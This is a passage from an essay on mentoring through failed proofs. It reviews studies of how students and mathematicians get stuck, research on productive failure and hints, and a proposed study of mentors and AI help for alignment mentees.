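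These interviews don't show how common each reason is. Melhuish and colleagues chose Rebecca and Jessica because they explained themselves fully, and both were looking back on work they had already handed in.

### Lakatos's method in an algebra class

A teacher can also keep the proof that starts in G and help the student improve it. Melhuish and colleagues suggest this as one of two ways to respond, and it is close to what the teacher does in Lakatos's dialogue. The student has still proved that the part of H that φ reaches is commutative, and can then ask what condition would extend this to all of H.

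Larsen and Zandieh's *Proofs and refutations in the undergraduate mathematics classroom* (2008) describes an abstract algebra class in which students reinvented some of the mathematics with guidance. Larsen and Zandieh saw strong parallels between the students' work and Lakatos's methods. Their evidence is a single episode, which shows that undergraduates can work this way but not that they learn more by doing so. They had also reframed Lakatos's methods to suit research on teaching, and parallels are easier to find when the categories are looser.

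### A mathematician and a graduate student on the same theorem

Students in a course may fail for reasons that no longer affect researchers. *On Similarities and Differences Between Proving and Problem Solving* (Savic, 2015) draws on a study of nine mathematicians and five graduate students, who worked alone and without a time limit, using a pen that recorded their handwriting and speech. They received notes containing 13 theorems to prove, one of which was much harder than the others. Six of the mathematicians got stuck on it, and only two of the graduate students tried it.

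The theorem concerns a set S with a commutative and associative multiplication. An ideal is a non-empty subset of S that contains the product of any of its elements with any element of S. The theorem states that if S has no ideal except S itself, then S is a group. This means that S contains an identity, which leaves every element unchanged under multiplication, and that every element has an inverse, so that the product of the two is the identity.

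Savic follows one mathematician, a topologist he calls Dr. G. Dr. G copied out the theorem, took a break of about an hour, and came back with an idea he had on a walk. He picked an element g and multiplied it by everything in S. The products form an ideal, which must be all of S, so every element of S is g times something. He then tried to write that g has an inverse, and got as far as "gg⁻¹ =". The right-hand side should have been the identity, but he had not shown that S has one. After half a minute he crossed out the whole proof and wrote "First need an identity, not given".

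The crossed-out idea was nearly enough. Multiplying g by a suitable element can give any element of S, so some element e satisfies ge = g. Any other element t equals gs for some s, so te = gse = (ge)s = gs = t, which makes e the identity. For the same reason, some element h satisfies gh = e, so h is the inverse of g. Dr. G had learned from the failed line that the identity had to come before the inverse.

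Dr. G then asked why having no smaller ideals should force an identity to exist, and considered looking for a counterexample. The graduate student, L, spent 41 minutes on the theorem. He started by supposing that S has no identity, and kept this idea for most of that time while making small corrections. He didn't check his proof at the end. Both crossed out failed work, but only Dr. G seems to have used it to work out what the next attempt needed.

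Savic also counted how often each of them monitored his own progress, and found 22 instances for Dr. G and 13 for L. This comparison means little, because Dr. G's work covers more than three hours, including breaks and some of his work on the next theorem. Dr. G also talked while he worked, whereas L was silent, so the recording would miss any doubts he had. Savic puts more weight on the kind of question each man asked, but the two still differ in experience, talkativeness and time spent. A mentor could still use the comparison by asking, after each failed attempt, what the next one will need that this one lacked.

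Savic thinks breaks are important for mathematicians, but his method can't test this because he classified every break as planning. Dr. G's walk produced an attempt that he crossed out within about two minutes. *Does incubation enhance problem solving?* (2009) pools experiments in which people set a problem aside and return to it. On average the break helped, though some studies found no benefit. The gain was larger for tasks that call for many different ideas than for language problems. Unlike checking a line of algebra, working out what a failed proof needs may be somewhat like the tasks that call for many ideas.

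People may also show visible signs that they are about to get unstuck. Researchers at the University of California, Merced filmed six PhD-level mathematicians solving problems and noticed that their behaviour shifted before an insight, according to Times Higher Education's *Scientists show signs of 'eureka moments' before they happen* (2025). If that holds more widely, a mentor might learn when not to interrupt, but couldn't tell from the signs what had been wrong.

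### Does it help to fail first?

Manu Kapur, a learning scientist at ETH Zurich, has long studied lessons that begin with a problem pupils don't yet know how to solve. He calls this approach productive failure. Pupils first invent their own solutions, which are usually wrong or incomplete. A teacher then builds on these to explain the standard method.

Statistical variance is a popular topic for such lessons. Suppose pupils have to invent a measure of how consistent a basketball player is, and choose the highest score minus the lowest. One player scores 0, 10, 10, 10, 10 and 20, and another scores 0, 0, 0, 20, 20 and 20. Their measure gives 20 for both, though the first player is more consistent. The teacher now has a reason to introduce a measure that uses every score, and the pupils know what was wrong with theirs.

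Tanmay Sinha and Kapur pooled 166 comparisons between lessons that started with a problem and lessons that started with an explanation. Pupils who started with a problem scored 0.36 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51) on tests of understanding and of applying it to new situations. An average pupil in that group would outscore about 64% of those who heard the explanation first. The order made no difference on routine procedures (−0.03). A correction for publication bias raised the 0.36 to 0.87, but the correction relies on the statistically significant results, so 0.36 is a safer guide.

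The benefit depended on several conditions. Children in the second to fifth grades did slightly better with the explanation first, and so did people learning general skills such as how to design a fair experiment. The benefit was larger when pupils worked in groups, when they produced several solutions, and when the teacher built the explanation on those solutions. These features were common in classroom studies, but the groups in those studies often differed in other ways, such as who taught them. The stricter experiments, which changed only the order, included far fewer of these features, so the evidence for the full method is weaker than one would expect from the number of comparisons.

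A more important gap for failed proofs is that very few of the studies recorded how often pupils failed. Most counted how many solutions pupils came up with, so the benefit may come from trying, whether or not the attempt fails. A mentor would hope that a failed proof teaches what doesn't work and why. Only one study separately tested whether pupils had learned this, and it found a benefit.

*Those who fail productively are all the wiser* (2021), ETH Zurich's announcement of the meta-analysis, also describes a university course in which students could attempt problems before five important lectures each semester. About 60% did, and their success rate was 20% higher than the usual pass rate of 55%. This is weak evidence that the exercises helped, because students who volunteer for extra work tend to be better prepared. If "20% higher" means that 66% of them passed, they might have passed at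 that rate without the exercises. The overall rate would still be 55% if about 38% of the other students passed.

These results suggest that a mentor should let a mentee struggle with a concept for a while before explaining it, but can simply teach a missing technique. In all these lessons, a teacher who knew the answer supplied it soon after the attempt. A mentee who fails at an open problem gets no such explanation, possibly for months, and the studies don't show that this helps.

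### Hints and finished answers

*From problem-solving to sensemaking* (2021) pools 118 comparisons, some of which tested whether helping students during their initial struggle changes what they learn from the lesson afterwards. Students who got help and those who didn't differed by 0.08 standard deviations, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Mentors often worry about giving a hint too early, but a well-chosen one probably does little harm and may also do little good.

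An AI system that returns a complete proof replaces the mentee's struggle instead of supporting it, so the mentee is more like a pupil who hears the explanation first. If so, a rough extrapolation is that the loss in understanding could be around 0.36 standard deviations. The pupils in those experiments, however, got an explanation that a teacher had prepared, and many then practised on problems. A mentee who receives a long proof and moves on could lose more, while one who works through it line by line might lose nothing. In either case, the day of thinking that the Duluth mentors recommended before asking an AI for help is a precaution that takes little time.

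### What transfers to alignment mentoring

None of these studies involved alignment researchers, and there appears to be no study of whether alignment mentors diagnose failed proofs correctly.

Rebecca and Jessica show that people can write the same wrong line for different reasons. This is the most transferable finding, because two cases are enough to establish it and alignment mentees are unlikely to be an exception. The proportions are much less likely to transfer, since the figure of three in 33 comes from algebra students and Dovetail's fellows may already have doctorates. The students also worked with settled definitions, whereas a proof about agents may fail because the definition of "agent" is bad. These studies offer no way to distinguish a mentee who has misunderstood a definition from one who has noticed that it is bad.

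Repeating Kapur's comparison on alignment mentees would be impractical. The study would need about 240 people, split into two equal groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.36 standard deviations. At six fellows per round, Dovetail would need 40 rounds to enroll that many.

Testing the diagnoses themselves would take fewer people. Suppose 30 mentees from several programmes each try to prove four claims that people can get stuck on for more than one reason. One could be the earlier claim about resisting a change of goal, since a mentee may be confused about "its goal" or just bad at writing inequalities. Two mentors who don't know the mentee read the page where the attempt stops, and each separately decides whether the trouble is with a term or with a technique. How often they agree would be useful to know by itself, because if they rarely do, at least one of them must often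 be wrong.

A coin toss then decides whether the mentee gets a question about the term or a technical hint. A week later, the mentee tries a new claim with the same difficulty, without help. If the diagnoses are accurate, mentees should do better when the help matches the diagnosis.

The 120 attempts would give about 60 matches and 60 mismatches, which is roughly enough to detect a difference between success rates of 60% and 35% if the attempts are independent. Attempts by the same person aren't independent, so the study should include some extra mentees. The analysis would also have to allow for one kind of help being better for everybody.

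Another 60 attempts could test AI help. These mentees would get a complete proof from an AI system when they got stuck, then attempt the same test claim without help a week later. Some of them could be required to write down where they had stopped before seeing the proof, which would show whether doing so makes a difference.
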